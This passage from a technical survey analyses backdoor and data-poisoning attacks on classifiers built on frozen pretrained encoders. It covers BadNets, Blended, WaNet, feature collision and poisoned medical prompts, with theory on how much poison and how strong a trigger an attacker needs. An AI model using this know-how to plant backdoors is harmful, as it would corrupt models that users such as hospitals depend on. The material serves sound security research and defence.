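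They compared both with logistic regression on ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then attack success rate, both in percent. The last two rows are versions of a universal backdoor attack, which targets many classes at once.

| Attack | Logistic regression | K-means | Zero-shot CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78.1 / 4.0 | 65.0 / 1.6 | 69.2 / 0.0 |
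| Blended | 78.6 / 9.1 | 65.0 / 1.9 | 69.0 / 0.1 |
| WaNet | 78.4 / 5.1 | 64.9 / 1.6 | 69.0 / 0.1 |
| Universal, patch | 79.5 / 0.1 | 65.3 / 3.2 | 69.0 / 0.1 |
| Universal, overlay | 79.4 / 0.1 | 65.5 / 3.2 | 69.0 / 0.1 |

Logistic regression averaged 3.7%, but the universal attacks lower that average. They poisoned only 2,000 and 8,000 images, which is at most eight per class if the attack covers all 1,000 classes. The other three attacks averaged 6.1%. That is low, but ordinary errors spread over 1,000 classes would produce only 0.02%, and the defense of Sabolić and colleagues kept the same triggers at or below 0.1%. The head had therefore learned a weak backdoor from each of these three attacks.

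Zero-shot CLIP had almost no attack success, as expected, since it never sees the poisoned data. It was 10 percentage points less accurate than logistic regression on ImageNet-1k. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy was 94.2%, about 4 points below logistic regression. Its attack success there was between 0.2% and 0.6%, no more than its ordinary errors would produce. The accuracy gap would probably be much larger for classes that web captions rarely describe, such as the findings on a chest X-ray.

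K-means lost more accuracy than CLIP and was less secure. Its attack success rates of 1.6% to 3.2% are surprising because it groups images without labels. Poisoned labels could still affect the results if the training labels are used to match groups to class names. The triggered images are also clustered, so they could form groups of their own.

### The failure on CIFAR-100

The same logistic regression did much worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, with the same encoder and training-set size. Attack success averaged 57.7% and clean accuracy fell to 60.6%. A ResNet-18 that Sabolić and colleagues trained end to end on the poisoned data was more accurate, although its encoder is about a hundredth the size of the pretrained one. The middle columns of the table give clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in percent.

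| Attack | ResNet-18 trained end to end | Frozen DINOv2 with logistic regression | Ceiling without a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 71.7 / 99.9 | 63.6 / 66.6 | 36.8% |
| Blended | 72.1 / 100 | 63.0 / 66.3 | 37.4% |
| WaNet | 70.8 / 94.7 | 57.9 / 52.4 | 42.5% |
| Frequency | 76.2 / 100 | 57.9 / 45.6 | 42.5% |

The decoupling method reached 90.7% with the same encoder and the same attacks, so the problem was not the features but how the logistic regression handled the labels.

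An obvious possible cause is the ratio of poisoned to genuine images in the target class. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so poisoning 10% of the whole set gives 5,000 poisoned images with the target label and at most 500 genuine ones. On CIFAR-10, the same rate gives 5,000 of each.

This count alone does not refute the label-noise argument. If the attacker takes the poisoned images evenly from all classes, about 50 of the 500 images in each class get the target label and 450 keep the correct one. A head that could not detect the trigger and fitted these proportions well would still predict the true class. But the target label is about 12 times as common as any other, and a head that fits its data poorly tends to predict the most common label. That would both lower clean accuracy and raise attack success, as happened here.

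The ceiling is the most attack success that this bias could explain. For Frequency, the bias could account for 42.5 of the 45.6 points, so the trigger may have contributed as little as 3.1 points. For BadNets and Blended, the trigger must have contributed at least 29 points, which is a substantial backdoor. Sabolić and colleagues do not report how often clean images received the target label, a figure that would separate the two effects.

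The ImageNet-1k results contradict the simple version of this explanation. At a 10% poisoning rate, each of the three standard attacks would poison about 128,000 images, while the target class has about 1,300 genuine ones. The target label would be over 100 times as common as any other, so the bias should be much worse than on CIFAR-100. Yet attack success was only 4% to 9%, and clean accuracy was about one point lower than under the universal attacks, which poisoned less than 1% of the data.

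This comparison depends on the poisoning rate. In their supplement, Sabolić and colleagues give separate numbers for the universal attacks but no exception for the other attacks on ImageNet-1k, so their default rate of 10% should apply. If they used a lower rate for those attacks, there would be no conflict.

At the stated rate, the imbalance alone is not enough to cause the failure. A likely additional cause is that the head was too constrained or had too little training on CIFAR-100, the smaller dataset. Logistic regression usually includes a penalty on large weights, and a penalty that is harmless with 1.28 million images can be too strong with 50,000. This is an inference, because no experiment varied the penalty, the length of training or the number of classes separately. The triggers also differed, since on ImageNet the BadNets patch was an Apple logo and the Blended overlay was random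 noise, but this cannot explain why images *without* a trigger lost so much accuracy on CIFAR-100.

A user can notice part of this failure before deployment. A linear head that scores 30 points below the encoder's usual accuracy is a reason to look at its predictions, and a large share of errors on one class would be a strong warning. The weak backdoors on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1k lower accuracy by only a point or two and would be much harder to notice.

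### A small encoder with a three-layer head

Zhang and colleagues tested the case where a user with little computing power downloads a small encoder and trains only the head. For their main CIFAR-10 experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 encoder with SimCLR on the 100,000 unlabelled images of STL-10, another collection of everyday objects and animals, and used a three-layer head. The attacker added 1,250 poisoned images, labelled as the target class, to that class's 5,000 genuine ones, so poisoned images made up 20% of the class and 2.5% of the whole training set.

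The frozen encoder hardly blocked the attacks. BadNets succeeded on 92.2% of triggered images and Blended on 89.1%, both with clean accuracy of about 85%. SIG, which adds faint stripes to correctly labelled images of the target class, also reached 89.1%. A general bias towards the target class cannot explain these rates, because at 85% accuracy it could produce a success rate of at most about 17%.

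The CIFAR-10 result also held when Zhang and colleagues trained heads on GTSRB, which has 43 kinds of traffic sign, and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The encoder for GTSRB was pretrained on CIFAR-10, and the encoder for the ImageNet subset was pretrained on 100 ImageNet classes. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in percent.

| Attack | GTSRB, 32 × 32 pixels | ImageNet-10, 224 × 224 pixels |
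|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 81.8 / 95.0 | 85.1 / 92.9 |
| TaCT, aimed at images of one source class | 82.0 / 89.2 | 85.9 / 95.0 |
| Blended | 81.3 / 90.4 | 85.0 / 40.4 |
| SIG | 81.9 / 74.4 | 86.3 / 55.3 |
| Adap-Blend | 80.9 / 69.7 | 86.4 / 24.1 |
| Adap-Patch | 78.5 / 28.2 | 85.7 / 6.5 |
| WaNet | 80.7 / 8.8 | 85.7 / 3.3 |

In two other runs on GTSRB, BadNets reached 91.1% and 96.4%, and Blended reached 83.1% and 92.1%. These differences between runs are small compared with the gap between this study and the DINOv2 results.

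WaNet, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend were the weakest attacks on both datasets. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to triggers that vary between poisoned samples. WaNet uses a fixed warp, but the warp changes different pixels in different images. This explanation fits the requirement that the shift δ point in a similar direction for most images, since a head can learn only one response per class to a given direction. The same attacks can still work well when the whole network is trained on the labels, because the encoder can then learn to map varied triggers to a common feature. In experiments by Sabolić and colleagues, WaNet reached a 98% attack success rate on CIFAR-10 with end-to-end training.

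The study also confirms that feature plots are weak evidence of safety. Zhang and colleagues used t-SNE to compare a fully fine-tuned network with one where they trained only the head. The plots showed a clear boundary between poisoned and clean images in the first network, but the boundary was blurred or absent in the second, even though the backdoor still worked there.

With this encoder and head, the attack needed few poisoned images, so removing most of them did not stop it. Activation clustering, a detection method that looks for separate clusters in the network's activations, removed 72% of the BadNets poison from CIFAR-10, leaving about 350 poisoned images, or 0.7% of the training set. A head retrained on the remaining data still gave the attacker's label to 76.0% of triggered images.

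### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies used CIFAR-10 images of 32 × 32 pixels and attacks with the same names, but they differed in nearly everything else.

| | Sabolić and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | DINOv2 ViT-G/14, about 1.1 billion weights | ResNet-18, about 11 million weights |
| Pretraining data | 142 million images | 100,000 images |
| Head | One linear layer | Three layers |
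| Poisoned images | 5,000 | 1,250 |
| Clean accuracy under BadNets | 97.4% | 85.0% |
| Attack success, BadNets | 5.2% | 92.2% |
| Attack success, Blended | 17.8% | 89.1% |

The poisoning rate cannot explain the gap, because the more successful attack used a quarter as many poisoned images. The number of classes cannot explain it either, because it was ten in both experiments. The target classes differed ("airplane" and "bird"), but that is unlikely to explain the difference between 5% and 92%.

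#### The encoder

The setups differ most in their encoders. An encoder that separates the classes widely gives the true class a large lead, so a trigger has to shift the features further to change the prediction. DINOv2's clean accuracy of 97%, compared with 85% for the other encoder, suggests that it separated the CIFAR-10 classes much better.

The type of network seems to matter less, and using a transformer does not guarantee the DINOv2 result. Zhang and colleagues repeated their tests with a vision transformer, the same broad type of network as DINOv2, and attack success was 87.6% for BadNets and 82.5% for Blended. This encoder was also weak, with a clean accuracy of only 72%.

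But a small, weak encoder isn't enough to explain the failure either. Huang and colleagues' in-house encoder was the same size and gave similar clean accuracy, yet BadNets succeeded on only 5% of images and Blended on 12%, even though they used twice as many poisoned images as Zhang and colleagues.

The pretraining images may explain the difference. Huang and colleagues trained their encoder on the poisoned images themselves, and matching views with and without the patch could have made it less sensitive to the patch. Neither the STL-10 encoder nor DINOv2 was trained on images containing the trigger, so this explanation would account for the low rate of Huang and colleagues but not for the one Sabolić and colleagues found with DINOv2.

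#### The head

Both experiments with low attack success used a single linear layer, while Zhang and colleagues used three layers. The effect of that choice depends on a detail that their description leaves ambiguous. They call the head a multilayer perceptron, which normally has a nonlinear function between its layers. Such a head can combine features in new ways and learn a trigger detector of its own. But they also describe the features just before the last layer as a linear transformation of the encoder's output. Taken literally, the three layers then amount to a single one, because

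W₃(W₂(W₁ g(x))) = (W₃W₂W₁) g(x),

and the biases combine in the same way. Such a head could represent no rule that a single linear layer could not, although it might learn at a different speed.

Linearity alone does not protect a classifier from backdoors. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 99.6% against a linear support vector machine on MNIST digits with 5% poison. That model presumably learned from raw pixels, where a trigger is always fully visible. Seddik and Seddik found lower attack success for a linear model than for one that learns features, but on synthetic data, with 5% poison and their strongest trigger, the attack on the linear model still succeeded 74% of the time. A linear head's resistance therefore depends on the encoder making the trigger faint or inconsistent.

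The amount of training may matter as much as the number of layers. Zhang and colleagues tracked the training loss during the first passes through the data. A network trained end to end learned the poisoned samples faster than the clean ones. With a frozen clean encoder, the head learned BadNets samples at about the same pace as clean samples and Blended samples more slowly. Early in training, the Blended samples behaved like label noise, but the finished head had an attack success rate of 89%. A head may never reach that rate if its training stops early or its weights are strongly penalized. Huang and colleagues trained theirs for only ten passes, which could explain part of the disagreement, but neither study varied the length of training for an undefended head.

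#### The triggers

The attacks may also have differed in strength despite their shared names. Sabolić and colleagues used a 2 × 2 pixel patch and mixed in the Blended picture at 10% strength. Zhang and colleagues used the triggers in a public toolkit, backdoor-toolbox, but do not list their sizes or strengths. A larger patch or a stronger overlay would shift the features more.

The 2 × 2 patch covers 0.4% of a CIFAR image. DINOv2 ViT-G/14 divides its input into squares of 14 × 14 pixels, so the user has to enlarge a CIFAR image first. At the common input size of 224 × 224, the patch grows to the size of one of the 256 squares, while an overlay affects all of them. The patch may therefore have little effect on a feature vector that summarises the whole image, which would fit the higher success of Blended and Adap-Blend on DINOv2. Zhang and colleagues found the reverse order on ImageNet-10,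 where BadNets stayed at 93% while Blended dropped to 40%. The change from small to large images therefore did not protect against the patch, though the pretraining data and the dataset also changed.

#### What would settle it

The most informative experiment would swap the heads, putting the three-layer head on DINOv2 and a logistic regression on the small STL-10 encoder, and train both on identical poisoned data. Attack success should stay low with DINOv2 and high with the STL-10 encoder if the encoder is responsible, and the results should reverse if the head is responsible. The test would take little computation.

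Neither study includes this exchange, and neither varies the depth of the head or the size of the encoder alone. Sabolić and colleagues compared DINOv2 with two CLIP encoders and found similar results, but only for their own defense. The evidence so far favours combining a strong encoder with a simple head, but does not show how much each contributes. For a user who has only one of the two, an attack may fail less often than it did on DINOv2.

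### Text classifiers and medical images

Most tests on data other than ordinary photographs have trained more than the head. *SCOUT* (2025), a study of poisoned text classifiers, compares full fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to the network's layers. Clean accuracy was 6.3 points higher on average with full fine-tuning than with LoRA. On a task that matches symptoms to diagnoses, for example, it was 86.3% rather than 82.3%. Attack success was also higher with full fine-tuning, which is consistent with the idea that a backdoor becomes stronger when the labels can change more of the model. But LoRA also changes the features inside the network, as adapters do, so the comparison does not show the effect of training only the head.

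In medical imaging, *BAPLe* (2024) and its successor *BAPLe++* (2026) keep the whole encoder frozen and plant the backdoor in a learned prompt. In a model that compares images with text, such a prompt is usually a short list of trainable vectors fed to the text encoder with each class name. The resulting text vectors act like the rows of W in a linear head, so a prompt can make the classifier associate a trigger with the target class.

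The attacker in these studies has more control than one who only poisons a dataset. In *BAPLe*, the attacker can use the encoder freely and mixes a small share of poisoned images into the training data. The attacker could be a dishonest company that adapts models for hospitals, taking a few labelled images from a hospital and returning a finished prompt for its task. *BAPLe++* adds the case of an attacker who uploads a poisoned prompt to a public repository, where others download it to use with their own clean encoders.

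Freezing the encoder suits this attacker because labelled medical images are scarce and full fine-tuning takes a lot of computing power. It also makes the backdoor harder to notice, since a hospital that checked the encoder's weights would find them unchanged. A hospital whose own data is clean can still receive a backdoor if somebody else trains the prompt. Linear probing therefore protects users only if they train the head themselves as well as freezing the encoder.

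## Theory of poisoning a linear classifier on fixed features

Attack success rates against frozen encoders have ranged from about 5% to over 90%. Several papers study the problem mathematically, using a linear classifier on fixed features and data simple enough to allow exact results. Fixed features make a backdoor harder to plant, but the proofs do not establish an amount of poison below which a linear classifier is safe.

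### What a backdoor costs with fixed and learned features

Seddik and Seddik study two equally common classes whose samples follow Gaussian distributions with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the samples spread in each direction. The attacker takes a fraction π of the samples in one class, the source class, moves them a distance α in a fixed direction v, and labels them as the other class, the target class. At test time, the attacker moves a source sample by the same αv and succeeds if the model assigns it to the target class. Because the classes are equally common, π = 1% means that 0.5% of the whole training set is poisoned.

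The model is a single quadratic neuron,

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c,

and least squares fits it to output +1 for the source class and −1 for the target class. Setting β = 0 leaves a linear classifier, which is the fixed-feature case. To apply this case to linear probing, read x as the encoder's features and αv as the shift δ that the trigger causes in them. In the feature-learning case, training also sets β, and u points in the direction that responds most strongly to the trigger. That choice of u is an idealisation, but when Seddik and Seddik trained u as well, it reached between 64% and 95% of the maximum response.

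With fixed features, the poison acts only through the average position of the poisoned samples:

1. The poisoned samples have the target label and lie a distance α along v. They tilt the weights w towards the target class in that direction by an amount proportional to πα.
2. A triggered test sample also lies a distance α along v, so the tilt changes its score by α times πα, or πα².
3. The attack works once πα² is large enough, so α has to grow as π^(−1/2) when the poison becomes rarer.

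A neuron that learns its feature can become a trigger detector. The squared term (u·x)² is about α² on a poisoned sample, and least squares gives it a weight β proportional to πα². The detector then changes the score of a triggered test sample by an amount proportional to πα⁴, so α has to grow only as π^(−1/4) to keep that change constant as π shrinks.

When π is small, the exact trigger strengths needed for an attack success rate a are

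fixed features: α = (1/T) · √(2k/π)

learned features: α = (1/T) · (4k/π)^(1/4)

with k = κ/(1 − κ) and κ = S(S + Φ⁻¹(a))/(1 + 2S²). Here S is the separation of the classes and Φ is the normal distribution function, so that Φ(S) is the clean accuracy. T converts the trigger's strength into standard deviations of the data. These formulas apply to a trigger that is unrelated to the difference between the classes.

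As an example, take S = 1.5, which gives a clean accuracy of 93%, T = 1 and a target success rate of 50%. Then k = 0.692, and the required strengths are:

| Poisoned share of the source class | α with fixed features | α with learned features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.8 | 4.1 |
| 0.1% | 37.2 | 7.3 |
| 0.01% | 118 | 12.9 |

An attacker who can poison only a hundredth as many samples needs a trigger ten times as strong against fixed features, but only about three times as strong against learned ones. Clean accuracy is almost useless for detecting the poisoning in either case, because it changes only in proportion to π². For small π, the highest possible success rate is also the same in both cases, at 98.5% when S = 1.5.

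Seddik and Seddik checked the laws on samples drawn from Gaussian clouds that they had fitted to image datasets. These are some of the attack success rates:

| Data | Poisoned share of the source class | α | Fixed features | Learned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 against 8 | 1% | 1 | 15% | 97% |
| MNIST, 3 against 8 | 1% | 5 | 59% | 100% |
| MNIST, 3 against 8 | 5% | 5 | 99% | 100% |
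| CIFAR-10, ship against bird | 1% | 1 | 33% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10, ship against bird | 1% | 5 | 42% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, ship against bird | 5% | 5 | 100% | 100% |

The 15% in the first row is no more than the linear model's ordinary error, since its clean accuracy was 85%, so the weak trigger created no measurable backdoor. But a stronger trigger and more poison raised the rate to 99% with the features still fixed.

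The gap between attack success rates of 15% and 97% probably overstates the effect of feature learning. In the theory, both models have the same clean accuracy, but on MNIST the feature learner reached 97% and the linear model only 85%. Something outside the theory must have caused this difference in accuracy, and it may also have affected the attack success rates.

### How far the trigger has to move the features

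The strength α means little until it is compared with the natural spread of the data. Seddik and Seddik define T as √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), so the trigger's size in standard deviations is

D = αT = √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

For uncorrelated features, D² is the sum of (δⱼ/σⱼ)² over all features, where δⱼ is the shift in feature j and σⱼ is that feature's standard deviation within a class. With fixed features, the condition for a 50% success rate then simplifies to

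πD² ≥ 2S²/(1 + S²).

A small shift is therefore enough in a direction where the data vary little. In Seddik and Seddik's formula, T = 1/σ for a trigger along a direction with standard deviation σ, so T is large when the variance is small, although they describe it as large when the variance is large. Their experiments used a trigger along the direction of greatest variance, where the attack is weakest for a given α.

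The right-hand side of the condition is 1.38 for S = 1.5 and never exceeds 2, so wide separation between the classes adds little protection in this model. This weakens the explanation that attack success rates on DINOv2 are low because a strong encoder gives the true class a large lead. The head also learns from the poisoned samples and can overcome that lead by increasing the weight on the trigger's direction. An encoder that packs each class tightly even helps the attacker if δ stays the same, because the smaller natural spread increases D. The encoder protects the user only if it reduces the trigger's shift by more than it reduces the spread.

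A shift large enough for the attack to succeed can be hard to see. The attacker who poisons 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 5.6% of the nine non-target classes, needs D between 5 and 6 for a 50% success rate, if the two-class formula is a fair approximation. A ResNet-18 encoder has 512 features, and a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation in each gives D = 0.25 × √512 = 5.7, assuming the features are uncorrelated. Two random images of the same class would typically be 32 apart on the same scale, so a shift of 5.7 would barely change which images are nearest to the triggered one.

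Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, also conclude that the direction of smallest variance is best for the attacker. Their theory explicitly allows inputs that are features from a neural network. It assumes that the attacker poisons a fixed share of the data and that the learner is flexible enough to fit both clean and poisoned samples. For Gaussian data, the required trigger size grows as √(ln n), where n is the number of training samples. It grows because an attack counts as successful only if the error on triggered samples shrinks as fast as ordinary error when more data are added. If the clean data do not vary in some direction, a trigger of any size works in that direction.

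A linear head with a penalty on large weights does not meet that flexibility assumption, because the penalty can stop it from fitting a very small trigger. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, include the penalty. They study linear classifiers on two Gaussian classes when the number of features is comparable to the number of samples. For the squared loss and a small poisoned share φ of the whole training set, their formula for the learned weight along the trigger's direction simplifies to

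weight ≈ constant × φα / (s² + λ/τ + φα²),

where s² is the variance of the data in that direction, λ is the strength of the penalty and τ is a constant that depends on the data. The penalty has the same effect as extra variance. It matters little where the data already vary widely, but it limits the attack in directions that they hardly use.

Rescaling every feature direction to unit variance before training the head may improve accuracy, but it removes some of the protection. A tiny shift in a direction where the features vary little becomes a large one, and the penalty no longer does much to suppress it.

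Flynn and colleagues let the attacker use different trigger strengths in training and at test time. For example, an attacker may be able to edit training images freely but have to keep a sticker on a road sign small. For a fixed test trigger, attack success peaks at a finite training strength and then falls. The classifier can fit samples with a very strong training trigger using only a small weight in the trigger's direction, so the weaker test trigger has little effect on its output. In the simplified formula, the weight peaks at a training strength of α = √((s² + λ/τ)/φ), or about 4.5 standard deviations for 5% poison and no penalty. When the training and test triggers have the same strength, as in the work of Seddik and Seddik, the formula for the squared loss has no such decline.

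Clean accuracy also rises with the strength of the training trigger, because the poisoned samples interfere less with the boundary between the classes. Flynn and colleagues confirmed both effects for logistic regression on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% poison, and Gaussian data with the same means and covariance gave closely matching results. This is good evidence that the Gaussian model can describe a linear classifier on real images. However, the accuracy effect depends on having many features per sample. Their experiment had roughly one feature for every three samples, while a linear head trained on 512 features and 50,000 images has about one for every hundred. The gain in clean accuracy would probably be much smaller there.

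### One poisoned sample can be enough

Under the budget laws, an attack can work with very little poison if the trigger is strong enough. With one poisoned image among 5,000 source images, the fixed-feature law for S = 1.5 requires a shift of 83 standard deviations. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that one sample can be enough even when the attacker has seen none of the training data.

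Their theorem on linear classification concerns a linear support vector machine, which minimises

½‖f‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y f·x).

Here f is the vector of weights, y is +1 or −1, and a larger C means a weaker penalty on large weights. The classifier has no intercept and predicts +1 when f·x ≥ 0. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Every clean sample has a length of at most R, and the classifier's outputs on clean inputs lie between −B and B.
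- The attacker knows R, B, C, the number of training samples n, and the training method.
- The attacker can insert one sample x_p of length r, in a random direction, with the label +1.
- The attacker can add B times x_p to any test input.

In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to most others. Let τ now be a limit that, with high probability, exceeds the absolute cosine between x_p and every clean sample. The attack succeeds with high probability if

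r > ½ (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)),

which is the same as C·r·(r − nτR) > 1.

To prove this, suppose training ended with f·x_p < 1, so that the classifier had not fully fitted the poison. At the minimum of the loss, the poison would then contribute C·r² to f·x_p. The n clean samples could each subtract at most C·τ·R·r, leaving f·x_p at C·r·(r − nτR) or more. The condition makes this greater than 1, which contradicts the assumption. So f·x_p must be at least 1, and adding B·x_p to a test input raises its output by at least B. Since no clean output is below −B, the result is never negative, and the classifier always predicts +1.

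If the clean data do not use the direction of x_p, then τ = 0 and the condition becomes r > 1/√C. Peinemann and colleagues also prove that the poison then leaves every prediction on clean inputs unchanged. The formula of Flynn and colleagues gives the same scale. With no variance and one poisoned sample in n, the trigger needs a length of about √(nλ/τ), with τ as they define it, and their penalty λ corresponds to 1/(nC). The penalty therefore imposes a minimum trigger length even in an unused direction, but a single poisoned sample can reach it.

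The experiments used raw inputs, including CIFAR-10 images to be classified as vehicles or animals. With a long enough poison sample, the classifier gave every patched test input the attacker's label. On CIFAR-10, the poison was no longer than the longest clean image, much shorter than the theorem requires, but the test-time patch was about four times that length. Such a patch would probably push an image's pixel values outside the allowed range. Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether a filter would catch the poison or the patch. They prove a similar result for wide ReLU networks under more assumptions, so a single poison sample can also be dangerous to models that learn their features.

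#### Meeting the conditions through a frozen encoder

An attacker who faces a frozen encoder controls images, and the encoder determines their feature vectors. To insert x_p, the attacker must find an image whose feature vector is x_p. The attacker also needs a change to test images that adds nearly the same vector to the features of each one. With a deep network, neither the image nor the change is guaranteed to exist.

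Length-normalised features remove the attacker's main freedom, which is to make the poison very long. If the encoder or the user scales every feature vector to length 1, then R = r = 1, and the condition reduces to

nτ + 1/C < 1.

With 50,000 training images and 512 features, the largest cosine between a random direction and the training samples would be around 0.2, so nτ would be about 10,000, far above the limit. To satisfy the condition, the poison would have to be almost exactly perpendicular to all 50,000 images, in a direction where the clean features have almost no component. C would also have to exceed 1, but Peinemann and colleagues used C = 1 in their experiments.

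The condition is sufficient for an attack to succeed, but an attack may also succeed when the condition is not met. The proof assumes that every clean sample opposes the poison as strongly as its angle allows, whereas in real data many of these effects would cancel.

Normalisation does not undo the test-time patch either. Without an intercept, the prediction depends only on the direction of the feature vector, so rescaling the patched vector to length 1 changes nothing. But the trigger must turn the features by a large angle. If x_p is perpendicular to the image's features, the patch in the theorem turns them by 45 degrees when B = 1 and by 72 degrees when B = 3. An encoder would have to be seriously flawed for a small sticker to do this to every image. With normalised features, a realistic attacker is therefore more likely to use many poisoned samples and a smaller shift.

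### Linear classifiers on raw pixels

In raw pixels, by contrast, unused directions are easy to find. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* tested linear classifiers trained on 8,000 images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing. The trigger was a 3 × 3-pixel white square in the bottom right corner. With 5% to 20% of the training set poisoned, the trigger succeeded on 99.3% to 99.6% of images against a linear support vector machine and 96.7% to 98.9% against logistic regression.

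The corner of an MNIST image is almost always black, so the square shifts images in a direction along which clean images hardly vary. The experiment also rescaled each pixel to unit variance. If a pixel is white in the 5% of images with the trigger and black in all others, the difference between black and white becomes 4.6 standard deviations. The trigger has nine such pixels.

The same study also gave random wrong labels to images without a trigger, which allows a direct comparison with label noise. These are the results with 20% of the training set altered:

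| Data and model | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, random wrong labels | Clean accuracy, backdoor | Attack success, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.1% | 83.0% | 89.8% | 98.8% |
| MNIST, linear support vector machine | 84.0% | 79.1% | 82.9% | 99.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 83.0% | 78.0% | 82.0% | 98.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear support vector machine | 76.7% | 70.7% | 73.4% | 99.4% |

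Random wrong labels reduced clean accuracy more than the same number of backdoor labels in every row. A linear model can't fit random wrong labels without misclassifying similar clean images, but it can fit backdoor labels by putting weight on the corner pixels. This result is the clearest evidence against treating poison as ordinary label noise when the trigger leaves a distinct trace. It is also consistent with Flynn and colleagues' prediction that a strong training trigger interferes less with the clean task.

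Linear classifiers trained on frozen features can also learn backdoors. In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021) trained them on features from a frozen AlexNet, an early image network. They used pairs of CIFAR-10 classes such as airplane and frog, with 1,500 training images per pair and a trigger of 8 × 8 or 16 × 16 pixels. To measure how readily a classifier learned the backdoor, they gradually increased the weight of the poisoned samples in the training loss and recorded the loss on triggered test images. This test loss fell faster with larger triggers, more poison and a weaker penalty on large classifier weights, as the formulas predict.

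Some settings kept clean accuracy high while the trigger mostly failed. Cinà and colleagues recommend a strong penalty for this reason, but their results are less clear for linear classifiers than for nonlinear ones. In their summary of the linear case, the safest settings have weak penalties, which conflicts with their general advice. Practitioners probably have to find the best penalty separately for each encoder and task.

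Linearity restricts what one trigger can do. A fixed shift δ changes the class scores by Wδ for every image, so it always favours the same class. Cinà and colleagues wanted triggered airplanes to be classified as frogs and triggered frogs as airplanes, and they had to use a different trigger for each class. This restriction hardly matters to an attacker who wants all triggered images to receive one label.

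### Where real encoders differ from the models

The mathematical results describe the head well but oversimplify the trigger by assuming that it shifts every sample by the same vector. A real encoder is nonlinear, so the shift depends on the image. If the shifts point in very different directions, as may happen with warping triggers, their average can be small even when each one is large, and the value of D calculated from it will then be small too.

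Nonlinearity in the encoder also changes how much trigger contrast the attacker needs. The π^(−1/2) law applies to the shift in feature space, but the attacker adjusts the trigger in the image. If the feature shift is proportional to the contrast, the required contrast also grows as π^(−1/2). If the shift grows with the square of the contrast, the required contrast grows only as π^(−1/4), the same rate as for a network that learns its features. If the encoder's response levels off, more contrast may not help, and the attacker would need more poison or a different trigger.

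Pretrained encoders also differ from random ones. Seddik and Seddik show that a frozen quadratic feature pointing in a random direction responds to the trigger with only about 1/√d of the maximum strength, where d is the number of dimensions, or 4% for d = 512. The less demanding π^(−1/4) law applies when the response exceeds roughly π^(1/4) of the maximum. A random feature's response is well below this threshold, which is 32% at π = 1% and 10% at π = 0.01%.

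A frozen pretrained encoder may still give an attacker much of the benefit of feature learning, even if no poisoned label ever reached it. The encoder has learned from millions of photographs to respond to edges, textures, lettering and logos, so it may already detect a trigger that resembles one of these. The attacker then only has to get the linear head to associate that feature with the target class. Random features would not be a safe alternative if someone else supplied them, because a malicious supplier can hide an undetectable backdoor even in random features.

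Users can check part of this on their own encoder by adding a common trigger to a few thousand clean images, calculating the average shift δ and the covariance Σ within each class, and comparing πD² with a value between 1 and 2. At 10% poison on CIFAR-10, the formula without a penalty gives a success rate below 50% only if D is less than about 4. Measuring D with the same triggers on DINOv2 and on the small STL-10 encoder would show whether the strong encoder reduces the shift relative to the spread, or whether the difference in attack success came from how the two heads were trained. A small D for one patch would not rule out a larger D for other triggers, which an attacker could search for.

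## Attacks designed against a known encoder

In the experiments described so far, most attackers picked a standard trigger without knowing how the encoder would respond to it. An attacker who knows the encoder can instead adjust the poison until the encoder gives it the features the attack needs. Such attacks often need no false labels, and some need no trigger. Most of the research dates from 2018 to 2021 and used small networks, so it is better evidence of how the attacks work than of how often they would succeed against a current encoder.

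### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced feature collision, which makes a classifier misjudge one chosen test image. Suppose the attacker wants a particular photograph t of a fish to pass as a dog. The attacker takes a photograph b of a dog and searches for the image x that minimises

‖g(x) − g(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

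The first term pulls the features towards those of the fish, the second keeps the image looking like the original dog, and β sets the balance. Anyone who checks the resulting poison p will correctly label it "dog", and the attacker never alters t.

If g(p) = g(t), every head gives the images p and t the same output, so a head that learns to classify p as a dog must also classify t as a dog. Training the encoder as well can prevent this, because the encoder can learn to give the two images different features.

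Shafahi and colleagues attacked a linear classifier that separated dogs from fish using features from a frozen InceptionV3 pretrained on ImageNet. The training set had 900 images per class plus one poisoned image, which was meant to make the classifier mislabel a chosen test image, the target. They repeated the attack with each of 1,099 test images as the target, and it succeeded every time, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong label. An earlier attack on the same task had succeeded 57% of the time. Clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%. The attack still succeeded every time when each pixel could change by at most 2 of its 255 brightness levels.

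The perfect score depended on the small training set. The head had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit any set of labels, including the label of a single dog image in an unusual position in feature space. A ten-class head on a ResNet-18 has too few weights to fit arbitrary labels for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. There, a single collision would behave much like a single false label, and the genuine images around it could outweigh its effect. But the attack works best on small training sets, and many users choose a frozen encoder because they have few labelled images.

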